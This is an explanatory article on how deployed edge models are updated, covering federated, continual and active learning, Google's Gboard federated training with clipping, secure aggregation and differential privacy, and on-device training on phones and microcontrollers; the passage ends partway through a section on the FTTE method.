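# Federated, continual and active learning in deployed edge agents

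## When a deployed model's weights change and when they stay fixed

Federated learning, continual learning and active learning are methods for improving a machine-learning model with data from the places where people use it. They matter most for edge devices, which are phones, cars, robots, sensors and other machines that run a model locally instead of in a data centre. Some of these devices only classify or predict, such as a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Others carry an edge agent, a system that uses a model to choose actions, such as whether a delivery robot should climb a kerb or go round it. Both kinds eventually encounter something their training did not cover, such as new slang, a changed road junction or a worn wheel.

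Developers can change a deployed agent in several ways that users often cannot tell apart. An update may alter the model's weights or only a text file stored alongside the model. The change may happen in a data centre, where engineers can test the result before anyone relies on it, or inside a single robot overnight, where they usually cannot.

### Weights, gradient steps and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers that determine the output, and training means adjusting them. A large model has billions of weights, but a model with one weight is enough to show how training works.

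Suppose this model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a weight w, which currently stands at 10. For a trip of 2 kilometres it predicts 20 minutes. The trip takes 26. The error, prediction minus result, is −6. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, for which a common choice is the square of the error, here 36. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes:

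gradient = 2 × error × distance = 2 × (−6) × 2 = −24

The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss. A gradient step moves w a little way in that direction, by the gradient times a small number (the learning rate) that the developer picks. With a learning rate of 0.01:

new w = 10 − 0.01 × (−24) = 10.24

For the same trip, the model now predicts 20.48 minutes, and the loss falls to about 30.5. The step is kept small because the next trip may be faster than predicted and move w back the other way. A real network does the same calculation for all the weights it is training at once, usually over a batch of examples, and then repeats it. Even the simple model in Google's *Linear regression* lesson needs about 1,000 repetitions before its loss stops falling.

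A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Developers can test it, release it, or return to it when a later version misbehaves (a rollback). *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make the model misbehave, and increasingly an outside body's approval all depend on the released checkpoint. These all refer to one exact set of weights, and a single gradient step after release produces a different set. The difference will often be trivial, but developers cannot establish that from the old reports.

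A model's weights do not change when it processes an input and produces an output, because using a model is a separate operation from training it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well also leaves its weights unchanged, although the company may collect that feedback and train a later version on it.

### Most deployed models are frozen between releases

Most deployed models are frozen, meaning their weights change only when the developer ships a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order for large language models as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the same practice as "train-then-fix" in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions.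 AlphaGo, for example, trained extensively and then played its match against Lee Sedol with fixed weights. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that human experts have to rebuild them when the world changes.

The reasons for keeping a deployed model's weights fixed are mostly practical. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that new training damages old abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for every update.

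Behdin and colleagues think developers freeze models too readily. They concede that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, but argue that freezing a model discards useful information when the system still receives a reward signal after release and the world is too large for any training phase to cover. One of their examples is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that updated itself from the results of its own matches. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes the choices that come next, which makes its effect hard to simulate beforehand. Behdin and colleagues report more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. They also quote Lyft's engineers as admitting that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. The example supports learning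 after deployment, but Lyft's conditions were favourable because the result of a match arrives quickly, a poor match usually means somebody waits longer, and the company runs the algorithm centrally. A robot maker with thousands of machines on the street can't count on any of these advantages.

### Four arrangements for updating a model

The table shows where training happens under each arrangement and how that affects testing. An over-the-air update is new software or weights sent to devices over a network.

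| Arrangement | Where the weights change | When the user's running copy changes | Who can test the new weights first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, replaced at the next release | In the developer's data centre | When the device installs the release | The developer, and outside evaluators to whom it gives access |
| Central retraining on data sent back by devices | In the developer's data centre | At the next over-the-air update | The developer and outside evaluators, if the schedule leaves time |
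| Federated training | On many devices, then on a server that combines their changes | When the devices install the combined model | The developer, but without seeing the raw data behind it |
| Training on the device | On that one device | At once, or when the device swaps in its new weights | Usually only the device, through checks built in beforehand |

Devices in the first two rows never train anything. The rows differ in the data used to train the next version. With central retraining, the device sends back some of the data it encountered, such as a clip from a car's camera or a suggestion that a programmer rejected, and the developer trains on it. MLSysBook's textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* lists established debugging and validation tools among the strengths of central training, and the need to move data reliably and trust whoever holds it as drawbacks. The retraining cycle, the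 interval between one released set of weights and the next, can be hours or months. A short cycle can look like continuous learning to the user, even though each released checkpoint stays fixed while it runs.

Federated training works in rounds. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of clients, which are the participating devices or organisations. Each client takes gradient steps on its own data and returns the change in its weights. The server then combines the changes, most simply by averaging them. If training on one robot's trips moves the weight w from 10 to 10.4 and training on another's moves it to 10.2, the average is 10.3. The trip records stay on the robots, so the developer cannot inspect the examples behind a strange result. The training copy can be separate from the copy that serves the user, which lets the developer hold back the combined model until it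 has passed its tests.

Training on the device removes the central checkpoint. A thousand phones that adapt separately end up with a thousand different models, and MLSysBook notes that there is no central point from which to measure their performance. Developers accept this to get a model that fits one person's voice or heartbeat, works without a connection and keeps private data on the device. The device can store a few test examples and reject an update that performs worse on them, but this check covers only the cases in those examples.

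None of this requires training every weight. Developers can instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. In the most common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter consists of two thin tables of numbers whose product has the same shape as the large table it modifies. The model uses the sum of the original table and this product. Training a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights directly means adjusting a million numbers, while an adapter with tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 has 16,000, under 2 per cent as many. As long as the developer keeps the adapter separate from the original table, removing it restores the original exactly. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for small changes but can't turn it into a manual on a different subject.

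Adapters can appear in all four arrangements, so describing the base model as "frozen" doesn't mean that all the deployed weights are fixed. If an adapter changes, the weights that produce the behaviour have changed. The research system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) even writes experience into low-rank adapter weights in the middle of a task.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

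An agent's behavior can change from one day to the next while its weights stay the same. The quickest cause is a change in its context, the text and other input the model has at a given moment: the conversation so far, the results of its tools, and the prompt containing the developer's standing instructions. People can read and remove this text. The conversation drops out of context when the session ends, but the prompt is included in every session until somebody edits it.

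A system with memory files saves notes from one session and adds them to the context of a later one, which is how a chatbot with frozen weights can appear to know its user. Retrieved documents work similarly, but they come from a collection such as a company's policy manuals. Both persist between sessions, and anyone with access can read, correct or delete them. Ordinary program code also shapes behaviour, for instance by capping a robot's speed whatever its model proposes, and it stays fixed until a software update. Some systems also store intermediate calculations to save time, but these are specific to one model and difficult to inspect or edit, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper that classifies agent memory by where it resides.

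Weights also persist, but nobody can find a fact in them and delete it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with a database, where an operator can delete a row. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes an unwanted lesson, along with everything else the model has learned since. Stored text is easier to manage, but Ding and colleagues warn that a fact the user deleted can survive in a summary the system wrote earlier. Of the 435 works they surveyed, 27 offered any form of rollback.

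An agent can improve while its weights stay fixed by saving lessons as text. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, gave agents four attempts at each of 97 simulated banking tasks. After an attempt, the agent could write a short rule to an external store and search for it later. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, it solved tasks at 1.6 times the rate it managed without the store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it solved them at 2.6 times that rate. The rules also worked for a different model, which weight changes generally do not. Mistral Large gained about 22 percentage points from a store that Claude Sonnet 5 had filled. These gains are large for a model with fixed weights, but the agents repeated the same tasks, sometimes after seeing the answer, and the feedback was always correct. The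 study therefore shows that agents can reuse lessons, which is easier than dealing with a customer unlike any they have seen before.

Moving memory into weights has its own drawbacks. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's history into a model so that it didn't have to reread the text on every turn. The model handled recent material well, but it lost older facts and could not detect when a fact had never been in the history. The paper's remedy is to have the model answer from its weights and then check the answer against a text store.

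Tablan and colleagues call improvement through memory files "continual learning", while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes weight changes from memory changes, which need different tests and repairs.

### Federated, continual and active learning

Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices. Each device trains the model on data that it keeps and sends the weight changes to a server, which combines them.

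Continual learning aims to let a model keep learning from a changing stream of experience without losing what it could do before. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). This happens because gradient steps on new examples change the same weights that the old abilities depend on, and nothing in the calculation protects those abilities. A developer can avoid the problem by retraining on all the old data plus the new, but that is slow and expensive, and it requires having kept the old data.

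Active learning selects the examples likely to be most useful for training a model, often those on which the model is least certain. This helps because a car fleet records far more than anyone could label, and most of it is empty road. A picture that the model rates 51 per cent kerb and 49 per cent shadow is usually more useful to label than one it rates 99 per cent kerb. Dupoux and colleagues argue that one of the main weaknesses of models that learn by observation is that they have no built-in way to choose their next data.

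A developer can use federated, continual or active learning without the others. Suppose a company has 300 delivery robots, all running the same model for climbing kerbs, in the week of the first snow. One robot finds a gate locked and saves a note that the gate shuts at six. This changes no weights, and an operator can delete the note in spring. Learning to climb snow-covered kerbs does require changing the weights. Each robot passes hundreds of kerbs a day and keeps data from the few where its model had low confidence or its wheels slipped, which is active learning. Wheel slip also serves as an outcome signal, a measurement of how an action turned out. While charging overnight, each robot takes gradient steps on the kerbs it kept and sends the weight change to the company's server, which combines the changes from all 300 robots. This is federated learning. The robots also mix stored examples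 of dry kerbs into the training so that the model does not lose its ability to climb them, which is continual learning.

By morning the server holds a new checkpoint, but the robots still run the old one. Engineers test the new weights on recorded snowy and dry routes, then on ten robots, before deploying them to the rest. They keep the old checkpoint in case they need to roll back. The company could instead skip these steps and let each robot switch to its own overnight weights. A robot on the steepest street might then climb better that morning, but the company would have 300 different models in use, and its test reports would cover only the old one.

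## Google's keyboard: training one model across many phones

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the best documented product that uses federated learning. Google's engineers have been publishing its design, training settings and live test results since 2018, when the app already had more than a billion installs. Nearly all public information about it comes from Google.

The keyboard's small language models suggest the next word, offer to finish a phrase, and re-rank the candidates as someone types a word. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has. They suit federated training because the next word a person types is the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples. People also write messages differently from web pages, and collecting the messages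 centrally would give Google a vast store of private conversations.

Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, trained the first such model for next-word suggestions. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's top suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, against 13.0 per cent for the older model, which worked from counts of word sequences. A neural network trained in a data centre on substitute text did equally well on that measure, so most of this gain came from switching to a neural network. But in live tests with users, the federated model beat both.

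### One round of training

Gboard keeps recent examples in a small database on the phone and deletes them after a set time. Training runs only while the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi, so most training happens at night. It stops if any of these conditions is no longer met. The early system also excluded phones with less than 2 GB of memory.

Eligible phones check in with a server, which picks some of them at random and gives the others a time to try again. In 2019 a training round typically used a few hundred phones. On average, 6 to 10 per cent dropped out, so the server invited 130 per cent of the number it needed and ignored the slowest. By 2023 Google was using at least 6,500 phones a round for its language models, mainly to strengthen privacy. A timer on each phone also kept it from taking part again for one to six days.

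Each chosen phone receives the current checkpoint and trains it on its own examples. If the resulting change in the weights is larger than a fixed limit, the phone shrinks it to that limit, a step called clipping. The phone then uploads the change. For some models, it does this through a protocol called secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of all the changes without reading any single one. The server adds random noise to the sum, divides by the number of phones and uses the result to update the shared model for the next round. If too few phones report back in time, the server abandons the round and keeps the old checkpoint.

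### Averaging, clipping and noise with three phones

The basic method for combining the changes is federated averaging. It gives each phone influence in proportion to the number of examples it trained on:

new weight = old weight + sum over phones of (phone's examples ÷ all examples) × phone's change

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three phones train it. Phone A has 10 examples and moves the weight to 0.60, phone B has 30 and moves it to 0.40, and phone C has 60 and moves it to 0.55. Their changes are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05.

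new weight = 0.50 + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.30 × −0.10) + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.51

Phone C supplies 60 per cent of the average because it has 60 per cent of the examples. For a privacy guarantee this is a problem, since a person who types a great deal could leave a visible mark on the model. Google's private training therefore clips each phone's change and counts all phones equally. With a limit of 0.05, the three changes become +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05:

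new weight = 0.50 + (0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.517

Here the difference from 0.51 comes only from the equal weighting, because clipping shortens A's and B's opposite changes by the same amount. Clipping matters when one phone's change is extreme. If phone A had moved the weight to 5.50, the new equally weighted average would be 2.15 without clipping but still about 0.517 with it. Clipping also limits the effect of a phone that sends a harmful change on purpose. In a real model, the limit applies to the overall size of the list of changes, and the phone scales down every number in the list by the same factor.

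The noise has to be large enough to hide any one phone's contribution, so its size depends on the clipping limit. Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7, meaning the noise has a standard deviation of seven times the limit. With the limit of 0.05, that is 0.35 on the sum. Divided among three phones, it is about 0.12, which would swamp the useful change of 0.017, but divided among 6,500 phones it is only about 0.00005. Google wants so many phones in each round because they make the noise small compared with the average while it stays large compared with one person's contribution. The training algorithm, DP-FTRL, also keeps track of the noise it has already added and adds only the difference each time, so the noise does not simply add up over thousands of rounds.

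### Uneven data and uneven participation

Phones A and B pulled the weight in opposite directions, and the average suits neither very well. Real phones differ in the same way because their owners write in different dialects and about different things. The mix of phones taking part also changes with the time of day.

*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) reports this in training a model that decides whether Gboard should offer a web search. Training was restricted to phones set to US or Canadian English, with a target of 100 phones a round. At night in North America, rounds finished quickly and the model's error fell. During the day, few phones were charging and the error rose. Yang and colleagues suspected that some of the daytime phones were older ones with weak batteries. Many others were in and around India, where phones often come set to US English and the owners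 never change it. The server was effectively training on different populations at night and during the day, and it had no record of who the participants were.

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point during a 38-day training run for a Japanese model, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never offered a task to 20.5 million of the others, and the remaining 6.5 million received at least one but were interrupted every time. Bonawitz and colleagues responded to the bias from uneven participation by saying that a live test would expose a bad model before release and that they had seen no problem in practice. But a live test averages results over all its participants, so a model could become worse for a small group of speakers without anyone noticing.

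### What a weight change can reveal

An upload can reveal information about the text even when the raw text stays on the phone. In the delivery example, the gradient was 2 × error × distance, so the number a device would send contains the trip's distance as a factor. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) makes the same point about logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions whose gradient is a scaled copy of the input. Larger models mix the inputs more thoroughly, but a gradient must still carry information about the examples, or the model could not learn from it.

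In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's own next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed. They could often put the words back in order as sentences. Neither training on small batches of examples nor having each phone add noise prevented this.

Secure aggregation protects individual updates from a server that would try this. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its change and the other subtracts. With the same three clipped changes, A and B might agree on 0.70, A and C on 0.20, and B and C on 0.40.

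- A uploads 0.05 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.95
- B uploads −0.05 − 0.70 + 0.40 = −0.35
- C uploads 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.55

You can't learn anything useful about a single phone from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 0.05, the correct sum. The real protocol uses much larger random numbers and has extra steps for phones that disconnect partway through. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of phones, which in 2019 limited each group to a few hundred phones. The server then added the groups' totals together.

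According to Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, this protection assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from what it receives, that enough of the phones are honest, and that the key-exchange software works correctly. Google did not use secure aggregation for every model, partly because it slowed training. Without it, users relied on Google's internal access controls and its policy of combining updates immediately without logging them. Even if the protocol works perfectly, the server still sees the sum of the updates, and the finished model goes out to millions of phones. That model could memorise a phrase that only one person ever typed.

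### What an epsilon of 8.9 guarantees

Differential privacy limits that kind of memorisation. It compares two imaginary training runs, one with all the data from a particular phone and one without it. Because of the noise, each run could produce many different models. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any set of possible results,

probability with the phone ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

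and the same holds with the two runs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) caps how much more likely one phone's data can make any result, and δ allows for a tiny chance outside that cap. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Clipping and noise make the calculation possible: clipping bounds what one phone can contribute to a round, and the noise covers it. Every further round in which the same phone takes part uses up more of the guarantee, which is the reason for the timer.

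In February 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) announced the first Gboard model with such a guarantee, a next-word model for Spanish in Spain. Its ε was 8.9 and its δ was one in ten billion. Leaving δ aside, one phone's data could make some result up to about 7,300 times (e^8.9) more likely. The guarantee would therefore allow an attacker who started out 50 per cent sure that a given phone's data went into the model to become 99.99 per cent sure. With an ε of 1, the attacker could become at most about 73 per cent sure.

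An ε of 8.9 is therefore a weak mathematical guarantee. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) calls an ε around 10 "reasonable" and one of 1 strong, and cites research suggesting that models leak less in practice than the worst case permits. That's plausible, because the worst case assumes an attacker who has seen every noisy update and knows nearly everything else about the data. But that research is evidence only about known attacks, and differential privacy is appealing because it also covers unknown ones. Google had already trained a Spanish model with clipping and noise in 2020, but the 2022 model was the first for which it announced a formal bound.

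The privacy bound applies to each device separately, so a person who types on two phones gets less protection. It does not cover the trial runs engineers use to choose settings. It also assumes that Google's server adds the noise, which nobody outside the company could check at the time.

Later Spanish models had stronger privacy guarantees. The 2023 version started from a model trained on public web text and made phones wait six days instead of one between turns, and its ε was 5.37. Distributing the noise better over the rounds then reduced ε to 3.42. The table gives results for some of the models Xu and colleagues launched in 2023.

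| Model | Rounds | ε | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), next word | 1,900 | 5.37 | Suggestions picked +0.29%, accuracy +0.48%, against the 2022 model |
| Portuguese (Portugal), next word | 530 | 13.69 | Suggestions picked +3.99%, accuracy +7.82%, against a word-counting model |
| English (US), next word, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 4.49 | Suggestions picked −0.30%, accuracy +0.15%, against a neural network without differential privacy |
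| English (UK), re-ranking | 1,220 | 9.01 | Words modified −1.99%, typing speed +0.38%, against the model then in use |

The large gains came from replacing old word-counting models. The private neural network performed about as well as one trained without differential privacy, which suggests that the noise made the keyboard little worse for users. The Portuguese model for Portugal has the weakest privacy guarantee because there were only 830,000 phones there, by Google's estimate, and each could take part up to eight times.

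In 2024 Xu and Zhang reported a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.994 for the Portuguese model in Brazil, which has an estimated 16.6 million phones. The model trained for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than twice. Those rounds had at least 24 million places to fill, so they needed at least 12 million phones. A language with a million speakers can't get the same guarantee this way.

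### When users' phones receive the new weights

When a phone trains overnight, it updates a separate copy of the model, and the one that suggests words to its owner stays the same. Bonawitz and colleagues state that users see no predictions from models still in training. Xu and colleagues report that the model launches after all the training rounds, usually several thousand.

Before launch, engineers may compress the final checkpoint to save space. They then check its quality and run a live test in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The test measures, for example, how often people accept suggestions and how fast they type. In 2018 Yang and colleagues still described sending out the finished model as a manual step.

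If many people start using a new slang word, Gboard may take weeks or months to learn to suggest it through federated training. Training alone took two months for the English model Google used before its 2026 system. The delay gives Google a fixed checkpoint to test and an older one to go back to. Gboard's language model doesn't change between releases, even though users' phones help train the next one.

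### Smart Text Selection: learning from corrections

Android's Smart Text Selection, which tries to select a whole address when somebody taps on part of it, learns from data that engineers cannot see. Google first trained the model on addresses and phone numbers taken from web pages and placed in random text, which looked quite different from the text on people's phones. *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (Hartmann, 2021) describes the switch to training on how people use the feature. If it selects "12 High" and the user extends the selection to "12 High Street", the phone has both the model's mistake and the right answer.

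The first attempts produced predictions that were close to random. The engineers could not look at the examples to find out why or to confirm that they looked as expected, so they had the phones report summary statistics, such as the number of examples and the accuracy for each type of text, and used these to find the bugs. Accuracy on selections of several words then typically improved by 5 to 7 per cent, and accuracy on addresses improved by 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the language. The same set-up worked for Japanese without further tuning.

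A correction is a better outcome signal than most because it contains the right answer. Yang and colleagues studied search suggestions, where the only signal was whether the user clicked or ignored them, and people ignore even useful suggestions when they are in a hurry.

### Synthetic typing data

Each training round a phone joins weakens the privacy guarantee, so it helps to start from a model that has already learned how people write messages. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google uses large language models to produce text for this initial training without access to any user's typing. The large model selects public text on topics people might discuss on their phones, turns articles into chats, or writes conversations from a prompt, such as one describing a user messaging family.

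A next-word model trained on this synthetic text was 22.8 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained on ordinary web text. After both models went through federated training on real typing, the one that started with synthetic text was only slightly more accurate, though it reached that accuracy faster. Xu and Zhang conclude that privacy-preserving training on users' data is still critical before a launch. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy.

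Google also uses the small models to help train larger ones. Its proofreading feature relies on a language model too big to train on phones, so Google trains it on synthetic examples. A small model trained privately on phones helps score these examples by how closely they resemble real typing, and those with high scores count for more in the large model's training.

### Moving the training into trusted hardware

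In 2026 Google moved the training from phones to its servers. In the new system, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of computing weight changes. On the servers, a program inside a trusted execution environment decrypts the examples and trains the model on them. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a running program's memory private, even from the machine's operator, and can prove to another computer which program it is running.

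Before uploading, the phone checks a public log that lists the exact programs allowed to use its data. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, then releases the decryption key only to those programs. The key expires after a set period. Engineers receive the checkpoints the program releases, which already have noise added, but never the examples. Because the training program is public, an outside expert can read it and check that it clips and adds noise as Google claims. Under the old system, phone owners could not verify what the server did.

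This no longer fits the usual description of federated learning, in which raw data stays on the device. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) had already proposed defining it by whether people control which programs may use their data, rather than by where the computing takes place. The new system may well protect users better than the old one, but Gboard users can no longer conclude from the word "federated" alone that their typing stays on the phone.

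For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them, whereas 8.5 million phones had contributed over 38 days under the old system. With all the uploads at hand, the program can also schedule when to use each one. Over 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, the old system could use the same phone up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The new one used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, so it needed less noise for the same guarantee.

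Google tested the resulting English model live, with 3.5 million phones in each group. It reports the privacy guarantees here on a different scale, ρ, where lower is again better and the Spanish model's 8.9 corresponds to 0.81. The new model reached 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one in use, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the rate of corrections stayed about the same. The 2026 paper also claims better accuracy for Gboard's models, but in this test the benefits were stronger privacy and faster training.

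An "externally verifiable" system still requires a good deal of trust. Somebody has to read the published programs, and the protection depends on processors from AMD and Intel. Daly and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses, and that the operator can see which encrypted uploads go into each round. *DIST-FL* (2026), a study from outside Google, found that a hostile operator could attack existing systems of this type by manipulating what goes in and out of the protected area, or by restoring an earlier state. Google's key service is designed to prevent such restoration by recording the latest state and refusing older ones.

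The new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, on as few as 14 machines. Model size was previously limited because phones computed the weight changes. Moving that work to servers removes this limit, but much larger models would probably need both graphics processors with the same protections and faster links between the machines.

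## Training inside phones and microcontrollers

The Gboard models trained on users' phones had only a few million weights. A recent phone can run a language model with 3 billion, but training all those weights would take several times the phone's memory. Many edge devices have far less memory than a phone. A microcontroller, the cheap single-chip computer inside a sensor or thermostat, may have 256 kilobytes of working memory, which is often too little even to run a modern image model. Two teams at MIT have looked for ways to train models on such devices, mostly by updating fewer of the weights.

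### What training has to store

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer's outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next. A device that only runs the model can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A device that trains the model has to keep many of them for the backward pass, which works back from the error through the layers to compute gradients. In the delivery example, the gradient was 2 × error × distance, so the device has to remember the distance until it knows the error. In a network, the gradient for each layer similarly depends on the activations entering that layer.

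Training also stores a gradient for every weight it adjusts. Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into weight updates, keeps two more numbers per weight: a running average of the gradients and a measure of how much they vary. Training in 16-bit numbers usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight. *ZeRO* (2019) put the total at 16 bytes per trained weight, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses.

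| Stored for each trained weight | Bytes | All 3 billion weights | Adapter with 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight | 2 | 6 GB | 20 MB |
| Its gradient | 2 | 6 GB | 20 MB |
| The 32-bit copy | 4 | 12 GB | 40 MB |
| Adam's two values | 8 | 24 GB | 80 MB |
| Total | 16 | 48 GB | 160 MB |

An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory. When training uses an adapter, the 3 billion original weights stay frozen and need no gradients or Adam values. At 4 bits each, those weights take 1.5 GB, and training with the adapter needs about 1.7 GB in total before activations. Activations still need memory because training has to pass the error back through the frozen layers.

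### Training in 256 kilobytes

In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022), Lin, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned image-recognition models with 250,000 to 480,000 weights on a microcontroller. PyTorch, the standard training software, needed 303 MB of memory for the smallest of these models, even when training on one picture at a time. Lin and colleagues reduced this to 141 KB.

Much of the saving came from not using PyTorch. The researchers' own software, Tiny Training Engine, works out the backward pass beforehand on an ordinary computer and puts only the finished program on the chip. The program applies each gradient as soon as it computes it, then reuses its memory.

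Sparse updating, which trains only a chosen part of the network, cut memory by a further factor of seven to nine. Biases, which a layer adds after multiplying its input by the weights, take the least memory to train. Suppose the delivery model had a bias b for the time spent at the door, so that it predicted w × distance + b. With the same error of −6, the gradient for b is 2 × (−6) = −12. Unlike the gradient for w, this isn't multiplied by the distance, so a device that trains only b doesn't need to store the distance.

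Training biases alone soon stops improving accuracy, so Lin and colleagues also looked for weights that would improve accuracy enough to justify the memory needed to train them. They first measured how much accuracy rose when they trained the biases of the last few layers. They then measured the extra gain from training all of one layer's weights, or an eighth, a quarter or half of them. One model had about 10^30 possible combinations of biases and weights to train. They assumed that the gains add up and searched for the combination with the highest total gain that would fit in memory.

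With 100 KB of extra memory, the search selected for training the biases of the last 22 layers and some or all of the weights in six layers, four of them in the middle of the network. Early layers have large activations and late layers have many weights, so the middle layers need the least extra memory to train. The selected schemes were more accurate than training the last few layers in full and used 4.5 to 7.5 times less extra memory.

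On a standard test of whether a picture contains a person, the model trained on the chip scored 89.1 per cent and used 206 KB of memory, while the same model trained centrally scored 88.7 per cent. This is a strong result for such a small chip, but the model had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it was put on the chip. Lin and colleagues also got most of their other accuracy results by simulating the training on graphics processors, after checking that the chip gave similar results. They choose which weights to train before installing the program, so a sensor can't switch to training different layers if its surroundings change unexpectedly.

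A microcontroller can also train a network from scratch if the network is small enough. Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, used a board costing $15 to $40 with 8 MB of additional memory. The network learned to distinguish a blank page, a cup and a pen in about nine minutes, using roughly 30 pictures of each. It has 20,595 weights, less than a tenth as many as Lin and colleagues' smallest network. At 16 bytes each, the weights would still take about 330 KB, which is over the 256 KB limit even without activations.

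### Why small steps disappear in 8-bit weights

Small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, from −127 to 127, with a scale shared by many weights. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.50 is stored as 50. A training step that should raise the weight by 0.003 would change the stored number to 50.3, which rounds back to 50. A hundred such steps should raise the weight to 0.80, but it stays at 0.50 because each step is rounded away. Rounding can also erase a small deliberate edit to a weight.

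The usual remedy is the 32-bit copy in the table above, which collects small steps until they add up to a whole unit. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully engineered low-precision systems for large language models keep a high-precision copy. One alternative is to round at random, so that 50.3 becomes 51 three times in ten. This is right on average but adds noise. *ECO* instead feeds the rounding error into the optimiser's running average of gradients, so that later steps make up for it. In tests on language models with up to 16 billion weights, this nearly matched training with the copy and cut the memory occupied throughout training by up to 25 per cent.

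Lin and colleagues corrected another effect of the scale used to store weights in 8 bits. With a scale of 0.01, the stored weight is 100 times larger than the real one and its gradient is 100 times smaller, so the gradient is 10,000 times too small relative to the weight. Biases have a different scale, so no single learning rate suits both weights and biases. To correct this, they divided each gradient by the square of its scale. Across eight image datasets, average accuracy was 73.3 per cent with 32-bit training, 64.9 per cent with plain 8-bit training and 73.5 per cent with the correction. With the Adam optimizer, 8-bit training reached 71.8 per cent but needed three times the memory.

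Nikdan and colleagues note that this approach works for small image networks but does not scale to large language models. *Decentor-V* (2025) found that, on another family of microcontrollers, training in 8 bits used just over a quarter of the memory of 32-bit training and ran 2.2 times faster. However, values can reach the limit of the 8-bit range during training, so the method is suitable only for fine-tuning a model already trained elsewhere.

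### FTTE: federated training with slow and small devices

Federated averaging usually assumes that every device can train the whole model and return its changes on time. *FTTE* (Federated Tiny Training Engine; Tenison, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions and extends sparse updating to a network of devices.

Before training starts, the server collects each device's memory limit and takes the lowest. It then searches for the set of weights whose training should improve accuracy most within that limit, much as Lin and colleagues did for one chip. Every device trains this same set and uploads only the changes to those weights, so a powerful phone trains no more of the model than the weakest sensor.

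The server is semi-asynchronous, meaning that it waits for a fixed number of updates but not for any particular device. In the experiments it combined updates whenever ten had arrived. Some of these come from devices that started with an older version of the model, so the server gives each one a weighting:

weighting = 1 ÷ (1 + age × difference from the current model)

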